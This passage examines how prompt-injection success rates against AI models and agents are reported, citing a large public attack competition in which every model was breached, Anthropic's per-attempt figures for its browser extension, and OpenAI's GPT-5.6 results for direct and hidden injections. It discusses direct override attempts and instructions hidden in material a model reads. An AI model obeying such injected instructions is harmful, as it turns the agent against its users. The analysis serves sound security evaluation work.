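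*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. With so many attempts, this shows that each model had a weakness but gives little idea of how easy the weakness was to find.

A success rate may be calculated per attempt even when the attacker gets many attempts at each target. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported successes as a share of all attempts. Anthropic's chart shows a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, down from 8.0% for the model alone. That is an average of 1.4 successes per environment, so the attacker may have succeeded about once in every environment, or many times in very few of them.

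OpenAI also reports the average share of successful attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override the model's instructions. Attacks hidden in material that the model reads succeeded 3.77% of the time. If tries are independent, a 3.77% success rate per try could mean that 50 tries break anywhere from 3.77% to 85% of targets.
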